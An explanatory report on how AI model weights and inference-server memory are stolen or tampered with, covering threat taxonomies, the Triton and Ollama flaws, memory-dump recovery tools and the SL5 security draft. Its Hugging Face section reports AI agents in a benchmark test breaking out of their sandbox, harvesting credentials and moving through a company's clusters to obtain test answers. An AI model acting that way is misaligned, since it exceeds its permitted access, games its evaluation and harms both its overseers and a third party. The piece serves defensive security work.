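# Why stolen model weights and memory dumps are more than ordinary data leaks

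## What does an AI server hold that an ordinary server does not?

An inference server is a computer that holds a trained AI model in memory and uses it to answer users' requests. Unlike an ordinary server, it holds the model in a form that will run on somebody else's hardware, along with the working state of users' current conversations. In most other respects it is an ordinary server. It runs a common operating system on a company network, and intruders get in the usual ways, such as through an unpatched flaw, a stolen password or a compromised supplier. The company that runs it probably keeps customer records and billing data nearby, which an intruder can take as from any other firm.

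### Weights and checkpoints

A language model turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine what a model outputs for a given input. To set the weights, developers typically start with random numbers, run text through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a large language model, they repeat this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

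A programmer can read the source code of conventional software to find out what the program will do. A file of weights cannot be read this way, because behaviour such as refusing a dangerous request or answering in French comes from billions of numbers acting together. RAND, an American research institute, uses "weights" for all the parameters that training produces. It singles them out for protection because they are the result of the large amounts of data, computing power and algorithmic work that developers put into training.

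A checkpoint is a file, or set of files, that stores a model's weights at one moment. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and again during fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a comparatively small amount of data, for instance to make it follow instructions or decline certain requests. The model's owner may therefore have versions on disk that no customer has used.

Weights do nothing until software runs them. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, distinguishes three things that people often confuse: the checkpoint, the engine (the program that does the calculations) and the server (the running service that users reach). The engine is often public. vLLM, one of the most widely used, is open source. The engine also needs a description of the model's architecture, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) note in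 *Breaking the Ice* that this description usually comes in a separate file from the weights. A thief who takes the whole model folder gets both files. If the architecture is unpublished and the engine is private, the owner has those to protect as well, because the weights are of little use to someone who cannot work out how to run them.

Settings can also greatly affect how well a model performs. Verma ran one checkpoint on a standard set of school mathematics problems, and it got 93.18 percent right. When answers were limited to eight tokens, with nothing else changed, it scored 0.08 percent because every answer was cut off too early. Not having the original settings would slow a thief down, but they could still find workable ones by trial and error.

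### From the model store into memory

Operators keep checkpoints in a model store, a storage system or registry from which servers load them. NVIDIA's *Model Repository*, the documentation for its Triton serving software, describes a store that can be a plain directory, with one folder per model and a subfolder for each version. The directory can be on a local disk or in rented storage from Google, Amazon or Microsoft. An operator specifies the store when starting the server and can change which models the server offers while it is running.

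A server that reads from rented storage needs credentials. The documentation of coffea-casa, a computing facility for particle physicists, shows a common arrangement in which the user's session receives the store's access keys as environment variables, plain text values that programs in the session can read. The example code uses those keys to upload a model, so in this arrangement one set of keys is enough to put a new model in the store.

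Kabakibo and colleagues timed how the vLLM engine starts up with 22 models. The engine first sets up its software environment and reads the model's configuration file. It then loads the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and builds an empty structure of layers, which takes about a tenth of a second whatever the model's size. Next it copies the weights from the checkpoint files into the memory of the graphics processor, the chip that does most of the arithmetic. Towards the end it measures how much graphics memory it can set aside for conversations. The whole start took about 20 seconds for a model with three billion parameters.

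In these tests the checkpoint files were already in the computer's main memory, because Linux keeps recently read files there when it has room. A server can therefore hold the weights in both graphics memory and main memory, in addition to the copy in storage. Some operators deliberately keep models in main memory so that they load faster.

Loading is also routine. According to *InstantInfer* (2026), a study of slow model start-up, it usually happens when a user asks for a model that is not running, a burst of traffic requires more servers, the developer updates the weights or configuration, or a machine crashes. Start-up took about 50 seconds for models below 10 billion parameters and about 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reports that each server receives and holds its own copy of the weights, even with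 systems built to load them quickly. A popular model is therefore copied onto many machines. Each needs standing permission to fetch the complete file because an inference server cannot work with a few weights at a time, the way a web server can query a customer database for a few records.

### What sits in memory while the model runs

Graphics memory holds the weights and, beside them, the KV cache. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it refers back to the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing them, the engine stores two lists of numbers for every token in every layer, a "key" and a "value" (the key here has nothing to do with passwords). The space this takes follows from the model's dimensions:

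bytes per token = 2 × number of layers × numbers per list × bytes per number

LLaMA 2-7B, one of the models Kabakibo and colleagues tested, has 32 layers, each of which stores two lists of 4,096 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte per token. A conversation of 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, takes up about 2.1 GB, and seven such conversations take up about as much memory as the model's weights. Newer designs use less memory. LLaMA 3-3B shares its lists among groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that refer back to earlier tokens, and needs only about 0.11 megabytes per token.

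The KV cache is sometimes stored away from the processor that computes it. NVIDIA offers software that moves it to storage, and some research systems keep it in a pool of memory that graphics processors on several servers can access directly. Traces of a conversation can therefore be on a machine that never ran the model.

Main memory holds more familiar material: users' prompts and the model's replies, the operator's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), documents the service has looked up to help with an answer, and credentials such as the storage keys. Much of this is stored as readable text. The *0. AI Security Overview* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, points out that a hosted model needs its input in clear text to process it. Input that was encrypted on its way to the server must therefore be decrypted there. Confidential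 computing is meant to close this gap, using processor features that keep data encrypted in memory and shielded from the machine's own administrator.

A memory dump is a copy of what a computer or graphics processor holds in working memory at one moment. It can contain prompts, credentials, the KV cache and model weights all at once, though an intruder may not be able to interpret all of it.

### The size of one copy

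The size of a checkpoint is close to the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes. Kabakibo and colleagues give the example of a model with 1.8 billion parameters at two bytes each, which comes to about 3.6 GB. A very large model might have 1 trillion parameters. At one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte (TB)

The same model takes 2 TB at two bytes per parameter and 500 GB at half a byte. Owners often choose the smaller formats to save memory and time, at some risk to quality. A thief gets whichever format the owner stored.

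The 1 TB model is about a hundred times larger than all the data stolen from SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. Intruders took 9.82 GB, including about 26.96 million of the identity numbers that a mobile network uses to recognise its subscribers, according to The Korea Times' *SKT to exempt early termination fees over customer data breach* (2025). That is around 364 bytes for each number and the data that went with it. Text records about people are small, though databases differ a great deal and one full of scanned passports would be far bigger.

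A checkpoint's value lies in having its numbers together and in order, which is a more interesting difference than its size. A single weight means nothing on its own, whereas each record in the SK Telecom data concerns one subscriber, so a thief who took a tenth of that file would still have data on a tenth of the subscribers. How long 1 TB takes to move, and whether anyone would notice, depends on the network and on who is watching it.

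### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harms by the property they affect: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, integrity means that only the right people can change it, and availability means that it works when its users need it. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses almost the same scheme, dividing attackers' aims into privacy compromise, integrity violation and availability breakdown. Its privacy category corresponds to confidentiality and covers leaks of both model weights and training data. NIST is also preparing sets of security controls for AI systems, aimed at all three properties, and names model weights and configuration settings among the components.

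A breach can expose a model's weights, its training data, what users typed, or several of these at once. Stolen weights hurt the owner first, stolen prompts hurt the users, and training data may include information about people who have never heard of the service. Copying leaves the original in place, so the service keeps answering requests as before.

A failure of integrity means the model no longer behaves as its owner intended. An intruder might replace the weights with ones that give worse or biased answers, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The owner cannot work out what the weights do by inspecting them, because nobody can read weights as they would source code.

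Availability is the least novel of the three. An intruder who deletes the checkpoints or shuts down the servers causes an outage much like any other, and the owner restores from a backup. In an AI-specific version, an attacker can slow the service down or raise its bill without breaking in, by sending inputs that make the model compute for a long time.

### Black-box and white-box access

Every customer of a hosted model has black-box access, which means they can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. The owner can count, slow and log their requests, and close their accounts.

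White-box access means being able to read a model's weights and internal calculations. An attacker with the weights can calculate which way a small change to an input would push the output, while a black-box attacker has to try the change and see the result. If the weights are on the attacker's own computer, the owner sees none of this activity.

NIST defines a white-box attacker more strictly, as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. An attacker who has the model and its parameters but not that data counts as "gray-box". Most thieves of a checkpoint would be gray-box attackers by that definition, since an inference server does not need the training data. The looser usage fits theft better because it is based on what the thief actually takes.

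### Where OWASP places a break-in

NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Those cover in detail how people break into servers, but include little about what someone can do with a stolen model. The AI Exchange, OWASP's guide to AI security, has a category for attacks that involve both.

It divides threats by when and how they arise. Some belong to development, such as tampering with training data. Others are input threats, which OWASP's *2. Input threats* describes as attacks through inputs that someone crafts for a deployed system. The remaining runtime threats reach the running system by some other way than through its inputs, and OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* defines its subject as conventional attacks that have AI-specific consequences. Two entries there matter most for a break-in:

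- **Direct runtime model leak.** An attacker breaks into a live system and steals the model's parameters from memory, from storage or in transit. OWASP gives two consequences: the theft of intellectual property, and the chance to rehearse input attacks on the copy, out of reach of the owner's rate limits, access controls and detection.
- **Direct runtime model poisoning.** An attacker changes the model's behaviour by altering the parameters inside the live system. Tampering with the code that handles the model's inputs and outputs can have the same effect, and OWASP includes it.

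The same group includes leaks of users' inputs and of the system prompts and documents that a service adds to them. Being listed in the catalogue does not indicate how often any of this happens.

OWASP has renamed these threats since an earlier edition, which called the group "runtime application security threats" and its first entry "direct runtime model theft". The term "model exfiltration" is more confusing. In ordinary security usage, exfiltration means moving stolen data out of the victim's systems, so a reader would expect the term to mean stealing the checkpoint. OWASP uses it to mean collecting a model's inputs and outputs, often by sending it many queries, and training a new model to imitate it. The new model is usually only an approximation of the original, whereas a direct leak can give an exact copy.

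OWASP's leak entry exempts open-weight models, since nobody needs to steal weights that the developer has published for anyone to download. The exemption does not extend to poisoning, because an intruder can still alter the copy that a particular company runs.

### The harms and their ordinary counterparts

Stealing a model or tampering with it leads to five harms, each with a rough counterpart in breaches that don't involve AI.

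| Harm | What the intruder does | Property that fails | Nearest counterpart in an ordinary breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy | Runs the model outside the owner's control | Confidentiality | Stolen software with the licence check removed |
| Help for further attacks | Rehearses on the copy, then attacks the original | Confidentiality first, then often integrity | Stolen source code, searched for flaws |
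| Exposed training data | Extracts data that the model retained from training | Confidentiality | A stolen customer database |
| Altered behaviour | Changes the weights or the code around them | Integrity | Malicious code in a software update |
| Lost value | Uses or sells what the owner paid to develop | Confidentiality | Stolen trade secrets |

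## How does an ordinary break-in reach a model?

All five harms begin when an intruder gains access to a model or the machines around it, and the intruder can get in by conventional means. Three recent cases show this: flaws in an inference server's software, an intrusion at a company that stores models, and a series of breaches at suppliers. The supplier breaches are the only case in which outsiders reportedly reached a leading developer's restricted model, and they could use it but not copy it.

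### The flaws in Triton

Triton, NVIDIA's software for serving models, had three flaws that together could have given an attacker full control of a server. The cloud security company Wiz published the flaws in August 2025 and explains how they combine in *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*. The attacker would have needed a network connection to the server, but no account or password.

The flaws affect one component, the Python backend. Triton can run models built with any of the major programming frameworks, and it passes each request to a backend that supports the model's framework. Several other backends rely on the Python backend for part of their work, so an operator could have been exposed without choosing to use it.

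The Python backend consists of two programs that exchange data through a shared region of memory. Its safety depends on outsiders not knowing the region's name, but one of Triton's error messages included that name. Triton also lets customers keep inputs and outputs in their own shared memory region, to avoid sending large amounts of data over the network. It did not check that the region a customer named belonged to that customer, so an attacker who had learned the internal name could read and change the backend's private data through what looked like normal requests. Wiz says there are several ways to go from this access to running code on the server, but it has not published the details.

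Error messages that reveal too much and features that fail to check ownership turn up in all kinds of software, not just AI systems.

The public catalogue of software flaws lists the three as CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334. Kovacs, in *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*, reports that the first two are rated high severity and the third medium. On its own, the medium-rated flaw only leaks information. Each rating covers a single flaw, so the ratings can understate what an attacker could do with several at once.

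Full control would have exposed the weights, prompts and storage keys that an inference server holds. According to Wiz, an attacker could steal the models, intercept the data they are processing, manipulate their answers, and move on to other systems in the company's network. Moving on to other systems is a normal next step in any break-in.

Neither Wiz nor Kovacs reports that anyone used the flaws in a real attack or lost a model this way, though NVIDIA's acknowledgement and patch are good evidence that a takeover was possible. Wiz told NVIDIA about the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix on 4 August, the day Wiz published its findings. During those 81 days, anyone else who discovered the flaws could have exploited them, and attackers can still exploit them on any server whose operator has not updated to version 25.07 or later.

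Other serving software has had similar flaws. Kovacs notes that NVIDIA fixed more than a dozen Triton flaws in the same round. A few weeks earlier, Wiz had disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which helps operators run programs in separate compartments on one machine. The flaw could let an attacker take control of the whole machine. Wiz considered it a serious threat to cloud companies that offer managed AI services, where different customers' models may run side by side. Ollama, another program for running models, has had a memory leak.

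### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a very large public site where users upload models, datasets and small applications for others to download. In July 2026 intruders got into part of its production systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company traced the break-in to a malicious dataset.

Hugging Face's servers process datasets automatically, and the intruders found two ways to abuse the software that does this. The company described both in a technical timeline on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary appears at length in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The first made the software return files from the machine it was running on, including part of its source code and its environment variables, which contained secrets and tokens. Services that pass on storage keys through environment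 variables, as coffea-casa does, would be exposed to the same attack. The second let the intruders run their own code.

The intruders used that one worker process to gain control of the machine it ran on, collect cloud and cluster credentials, and move into several internal clusters (groups of machines that an operator manages as one). ZenML, a software vendor that summarised the incident, describes a single credential with administrator rights on several clusters, which may be one reason they could move so far. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an article from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes daily notes on security incidents, attributes most of what the intruders achieved after they could run code to exposed service credentials. Its remedies are to give each program as few permissions as possible and to make credentials expire quickly.

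The intruders that broke into Hugging Face were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face had worked out that software was running the attack, but not whose it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks in order to measure how well they could do them. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must find and exploit software flaws. Both companies concluded that the agents broke in to look for the benchmark's answers. The "frontier lab" in the title of Hugging Face's timeline is therefore OpenAI.

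#### What the agents reached

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which ran from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent much of that time preparing elsewhere. They were inside Hugging Face's own systems for about two and a half days, according to Dubach, who compares the companies' successive statements in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Fortune (2026) reports from the timeline that most of the actions failed.

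The attempts that worked still gave the agents access to an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a few of the company's source code repositories, according to Dubach, who draws on the timeline. The agents also obtained write permissions. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents opened one stored object that contained 136 keys.

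They took much less from customers. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, according to the account Schneier quotes, and the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. The companies describe these datasets slightly differently. OpenAI says its models obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, while Hugging Face says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the benchmark. Dubach points out that Hugging Face used stronger wording at first and changed it on 30 July.

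#### Whether anyone tampered with the models

Hugging Face said in its first disclosure, on 16 July, that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and that it had checked its published software packages and found them clean. It was then still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. The later timeline gives the same conclusion. Dubach also reports from it that no unauthorised change to the company's code had gone out to users, and that the machines examined had not written anything to the database.

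Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents left the models alone is reassuring, but it is based only on the records the company could recover and examine, and the agents had permission to change some things. The company did have help from outside forensic specialists. Checking a file of weights for tampering is a separate problem for its owner.

An intruder who replaced a popular public model on Hugging Face could affect every company that loaded it afterwards. These agents had little reason to do that, since they were after the answers to a test, and they were fairly careful. According to Fortune, Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, said the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a trial mode that simulates an action without carrying it out. An intruder with the same access who wanted to do damage could have behaved quite differently.

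The agents used familiar methods, and the SANS Internet Storm Center writer says their speed and autonomy were new. Hugging Face has since closed the two routes in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The agents had moved between its clusters over a weekend, and the company has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

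### From LiteLLM to Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, a series of breaches reportedly helped outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the series began when a group known as TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets a program send requests to models from many providers. Another group, Lapsus$, then used that compromise to get into Mercor, a startup that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The thieves allegedly took about 4 TB of data, including job candidates' profiles and personal information. Mercor now faces several class actions, and Meta has paused its contracts with the company.

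This was an ordinary supply-chain breach, but Mercor also handled data from AI developers, and the stolen material reportedly revealed how Anthropic had named and organised its earlier models.

The people who reached Mythos belonged to a private Discord chat group that collects information about unreleased models, The Next Web reports. One of them had credentials from working for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined those credentials with details from the Mercor breach to work out where the model was online, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its members then used Mythos regularly but kept to simple tasks such as building websites, which Tom's Hardware says they did to avoid Anthropic's attention.

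They had only black-box access, and none of these reports describes them copying the weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut them off once it knew which accounts they were using.

Nearly all of this comes from Bloomberg, whose source was a member of the group who provided screenshots and a live demonstration. This is fairly good evidence that the group could use the model, but weaker evidence of how they got in. Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and that it saw no sign of the activity reaching its own systems.

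The Mercor data helped the group find the right address, but they might eventually have guessed it anyway, and the contractor's employee already had a working login. Tom's Hardware seems to overstate the connection when it writes that the breach at Anthropic happened because of the breach at Mercor.

A compromised supplier could do more harm if its software ran on the inference server. Malicious code in that software would have the software's permissions, which might include read access to the weights. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that this happened at Anthropic.

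### Attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 routes to a model's weights, many of them as ordinary as these three. Others better suit an intelligence service, such as bribing or threatening an employee, getting an agent hired, entering the building, or picking up the signals hardware gives off as it runs.

How realistic a route is depends on the attacker. RAND therefore sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at a given level should probably be able to stop attackers of the corresponding class.

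| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
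| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable such organisations | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The steps between security levels are very uneven. Going from SL4 to SL5 means preparing for an attacker with ten times the people and a hundred times the money. The classes are also expert judgements about what different attackers can do, so a developer cannot measure its level the way it can measure how quickly it installs patches.

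The three cases fit this scale only roughly. The people who used Mythos seem to have spent very little, but one of them was an insider of sorts, and RAND puts insiders alongside criminal syndicates at SL3. The agents at Hugging Face are harder to place because RAND measures effort in people and months, and the agents carried out thousands of actions in a few days without a person approving each one. If such agents become cheap, an attacker with a small budget could attempt what RAND assumed would take a large team. One incident, in which a leading developer supplied the models and the computing power, doesn't show how far that has already happened.

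RAND also recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. This is awkward for a popular service, which runs many copies at once.

### What SL5 would require

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (draft version 0.1, March 2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues try to work out in detail what the top level would involve. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from AI developers. The draft thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but notes that this does not imply their endorsement. It concentrates on requirements that take years to meet, such as special buildings and hardware, because a developer could not add them quickly when the need arose.

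Besides weights, Thiergart and colleagues would protect research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could use to plant a backdoor, and outputs that an attacker could use to train an imitation.

The weights would be kept in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated parts of a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single building and contain only the software it needs. Only code that the developer had tested and cryptographically signed could run there. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if the other protections fail, so larger amounts of data would have to leave on encrypted drives.

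The buildings would follow many of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified information. They would have double-door entrances that admit one person at a time and shielding against stray radio signals. Staff would fall into five tiers, with more vetting and monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the highest tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs.

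Some of this depends on hardware that nobody can buy yet. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer the chips are plugged into. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on that computer's main processor for this protection, and chip makers generally don't claim to protect against physical attacks. An attacker might also combine operations that the chip allows individually into a sequence that leaks the weights, which current chips cannot prevent.

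#### How the draft would apply to the three cases

The Hugging Face agents got in through a dataset. Under the draft, data from outside would wait in an isolated area until automated checks and a human reviewer had cleared it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content prepared by a skilled attacker. The rule that only signed code may run would be a second barrier around the weights, since the agents' code would not have had a valid signature.

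The Triton flaws are harder to deal with, because a server that answers the public must be connected to it, and the draft's network has no such connection. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer to need SL5 mainly when its models can do most AI research by themselves and would be worth more inside the company than as a product. A developer that also wanted to sell access to such a model would have to keep a copy somewhere less secure, or sell only weaker models. The draft keeps the most valuable weights off the ordinary inference server, but that server remains a way in.

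In the Mythos case, stricter vetting and monitoring might have caught or deterred the contractor's employee. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out an intelligence service's recruits without a government's help. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against an intelligence service. If no one can, developers might no longer be able to train one model across several sites, which would be a considerable setback.

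The draft also treats AI models as possible insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but this version has no measures aimed specifically at them. The idea became less hypothetical four months later, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, although they did so to get a set of answers.

### How secure developers are today

Developers do not appear to be at SL5. The task force hopes to make that level possible by 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues describe some of their requirements as significant departures from current practice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls protecting weights from top-tier attackers "one of the hardest problems in AI security". From this we can infer an upper limit on developers' security, but little about where any particular company stands below it. An outsider would struggle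 to tell whether a developer had reached SL2, which means stopping a lone professional, or SL4, which means stopping a routine operation by a capable state.

None of the three cases is a confirmed theft of weights from a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models. The Triton flaws have no known victim, Hugging Face mainly stores other people's models, and the Mythos group got access to the model but not its weights. Weights have leaked in other ways. Meta's LLaMA, for example, leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers. Publicly confirmed cases are a poor guide to how often thefts happen, because a thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place. The owner may not notice, or may notice and prefer not to announce it.

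## What can be recovered from a memory dump?

A complete memory dump can be enough to rebuild a working model, even when the owner encrypts every stored checkpoint. Researchers have done this with models of up to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary machines without special memory protection. A dump from one part of a large server gives an intruder less, though it may still contain credentials, prompts and other people's conversations.

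### Why encrypting the files is not enough

Encryption protects a stored checkpoint because a thief who copies the file also needs the key. That protection ends when a server loads the model. Processors cannot do useful arithmetic on numbers in ordinary encrypted form, so the server has to decrypt the weights first. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes them as far too slow for running language models.

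A language model reads its weights for every token it writes, so they stay decrypted in graphics memory for as long as the service runs. Many other programs need a secret only briefly, as when a payment system decrypts one card number, uses it and wipes it from memory. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) call the weights an unusually stable target, because an attacker who gets only part of the data on one attempt can come back for the rest.

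### How AiP rebuilds a model

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann et al., 2024) presents AiP, a tool that recovers a model from memory dumps so investigators can examine it after an accident or an attack. They may have no usable stored copy, because the file is encrypted or the model has kept learning since its owner installed it. A thief with the same dumps could use the same method.

AiP works from two dumps, one of main memory and one of graphics memory. Graphics memory holds the weights as long runs of numbers, with no markers between layers. The software that manages the model records the layer boundaries in main memory, so AiP starts there.

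AiP first looks for the model object, the entry in main memory that describes the model as a whole. It finds the running Python program in the operating system's list of active processes, then goes to Python's garbage collector, which tracks the program's objects to free unused memory. AiP searches these objects for one that looks like a model, for instance because its type is "ResNet" (a well-known design for recognising images), and checks that its contents fit.

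The model object lists each layer's name and dimensions but often has no direct link to the weights. AiP therefore searches main memory again for lower-level records with matching names and dimensions. Each record gives the address of a block of weights, which is usually in graphics memory. AiP discards records that are corrupt, that the program no longer uses, or that don't point to a valid block. The first layer of MobileNetV1, a small image model, has 864 weights (3 × 3 × 3 × 32). AiP found three candidate records for it and ruled out two.

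The last step is to make the model run again. The addresses in the dump are useless on another machine because the operating system places programs at different addresses each time they start. So AiP creates an empty model with the same structure in a new process and copies the recovered weights into it, layer by layer.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on 30 models, covering five designs, each built in three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow, the two most popular frameworks for building models. The largest had about 94.6 million parameters. AiP recovered every weight of all 30, and each rebuilt model scored exactly the same as the original on the same test data. Recovery took between 1 and 11 minutes for the PyTorch models and between 17 minutes and about six hours for the TensorFlow models. TensorFlow took longer because its records are less closely linked and AiP had more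 false candidates to rule out.

The method also worked on models that were still training. The team took ten snapshots of each of two models at five-minute intervals, and each rebuilt copy performed just as the original had at the time of the snapshot.

These models are small by current standards. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 10,000 times larger than the largest of them. Recovery time did not rise in proportion to size in the tests, which is encouraging for both investigators and thieves, but the tests covered only a narrow range of sizes.

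### What the recovered copy was good for

To show why an investigator would want the copy, Oygenblik and colleagues planted backdoors in 24 models that read traffic signs. They added marked images to the training data so that the models would mistake a sign with a particular mark for a speed limit sign. They then searched for the backdoors with two existing tools.

One tool, AEVA, needs only black-box access. It ran for roughly 41 to 58 hours per model and found none of the backdoors. The other, Neural Cleanse, needs white-box access, which AiP had made possible. It took about 1.4 hours per model and found every backdoor. It also raised four false alarms, which the team could distinguish from the real backdoors by their scores. The 1.4 hours exclude the time to recover the model, but even with six hours added, the white-box check was much faster.

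Some of the planted backdoors barely worked. In one model the mark fooled the classifier only 1.3 percent of the time, so a black-box test could reasonably miss it. But AEVA also missed backdoors that worked more than 98 percent of the time. The experiment compared only one tool of each kind, so a better black-box tool might have found some of the backdoors AEVA missed. White-box access helped the defender here, but an attacker can also use it to prepare attacks on the live service.

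### Recovering the code as well

AiP recovers the weights and the arrangement of the layers, which is enough to run a copy of the model if it consists of standard parts. Companies often add layers of their own, and the copy won't run without the code for those layers. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, for a security conference in February 2026) describes a second tool that recovers this code.

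While a Python program runs, its instructions are in memory in a compiled form. A tool called Zen collects these instructions and picks out the ones that belong to the layers of a company's model. It then compares the model with a library of public models to find the one the company started from. An intruder or investigator can download that public model and the software it depends on, and Zen patches in whatever the company changed or added. This avoids reconstructing the whole software environment from memory, which Zen's developers consider impractical.

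The main example is a drone whose maker has encrypted the weights and altered the code to hinder inspection. The drone's software contained 59,054 functions, or separate pieces of code, and Zen identified 342 of them as part of the model. It traced the model to YOLOv5, a public model that locates objects in images, and found eleven functions and nine classes (larger units of code) that differed from the public version or were missing from it. Once the copy was running, the team used a standard technique to calculate small changes to images that would make the model fail. The changes worked 82.3 percent of the time.

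The drone is hypothetical, and the team reports no test on an aircraft. Its model appears to be a published variant of YOLOv5 that the team had trained on drone footage. The figure still gives a fair idea of what white-box access makes possible, because the recovered model scored the same as the original on ordinary images.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested Zen on 21 models, seven public ones and 14 customised versions of those. Zen traced every model to the right starting point, including one in which 83.3 percent of the functions had changed. All 21 then ran with the same or very nearly the same performance as before. When the team tried exporting only the weights and layers in a common file format, 13 of the 14 customised models failed to run.

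The largest model was Meta's Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Zen traced it to its predecessor, Llama 2. The evidence that the Llama models were recovered intact is weaker than for the others. Meta has not released their training data, so the team gave each model 100 text samples and judged by hand whether its output was sensible.

Zen shows that a memory dump of the running program can contain much of the code needed to use stolen weights, so keeping the architecture and engine private may not make the weights useless to a thief. However, every model in the tests descended from a public one in Zen's library. If a leading developer has designed its model from scratch, Zen would have no related model to patch, and a thief would have to work from the compiled instructions alone. That would be slower, but probably not impossible for a skilled team.

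### What an intruder would need

Both tools need a complete and undamaged copy of memory, which normally requires administrator rights on the machine. AiP copied graphics memory using a feature of NVIDIA's debugging software that pauses the running program during the copy. On a busy service this would interrupt users, and the operator might well notice. Both tools are also built for common Python frameworks. If a company had written its own framework, the intruder would first have to work out how it arranges data in memory. Neither tool is meant to work where the hardware encrypts memory or otherwise prevents a dump.

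An intruder with this much control could often take the checkpoint more easily by using the server's permission to read it. A memory dump is more attractive when the checkpoint is encrypted and the intruder can't get the key, or when the model has changed since the owner last saved it.

Size is the main obstacle with the largest models. Suppose a graphics processor has 192 GB of memory and the model takes up 1 TB:

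192 GB ÷ 1,000 GB = 0.192

One processor can hold at most about a fifth of the model, and less in practice because the KV cache also needs room. If the owner uses a number format half that size, the share rises to nearly two-fifths. Depending on how the operator has divided the model, the thief would have either a slice of every layer or a few complete layers, and neither is enough to generate answers. The thief would need dumps from at least six processors and would have to work out how the parts fit together. The AiP and Zen tests used machines with one graphics processor each, so they do not show how hard it would be to recover a model this way.

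### When only part of memory leaks

An attacker who exploits a memory leak usually gets a fragment of memory without controlling the machine. In May 2026, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) disclosed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-7482, in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computers. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an Ollama server read data from its memory without logging in. Ollama did not check the size stated in a model file, so a file with a false size made it read past the end of the memory it had set aside, a kind of programming mistake that is decades old.

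Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, the software company's notice about the flaw, lists API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another), environment variables, system prompts and users' conversations as sensitive data that could leak. The Hacker News adds that engineers often connect Ollama to coding tools, and quotes Cyera researcher Dor Attias, who warns that everything those tools produce also passes through the server's memory. An attacker could therefore obtain a company's private source code. The weights would usually matter less, since people mostly use Ollama to run open-weight models.

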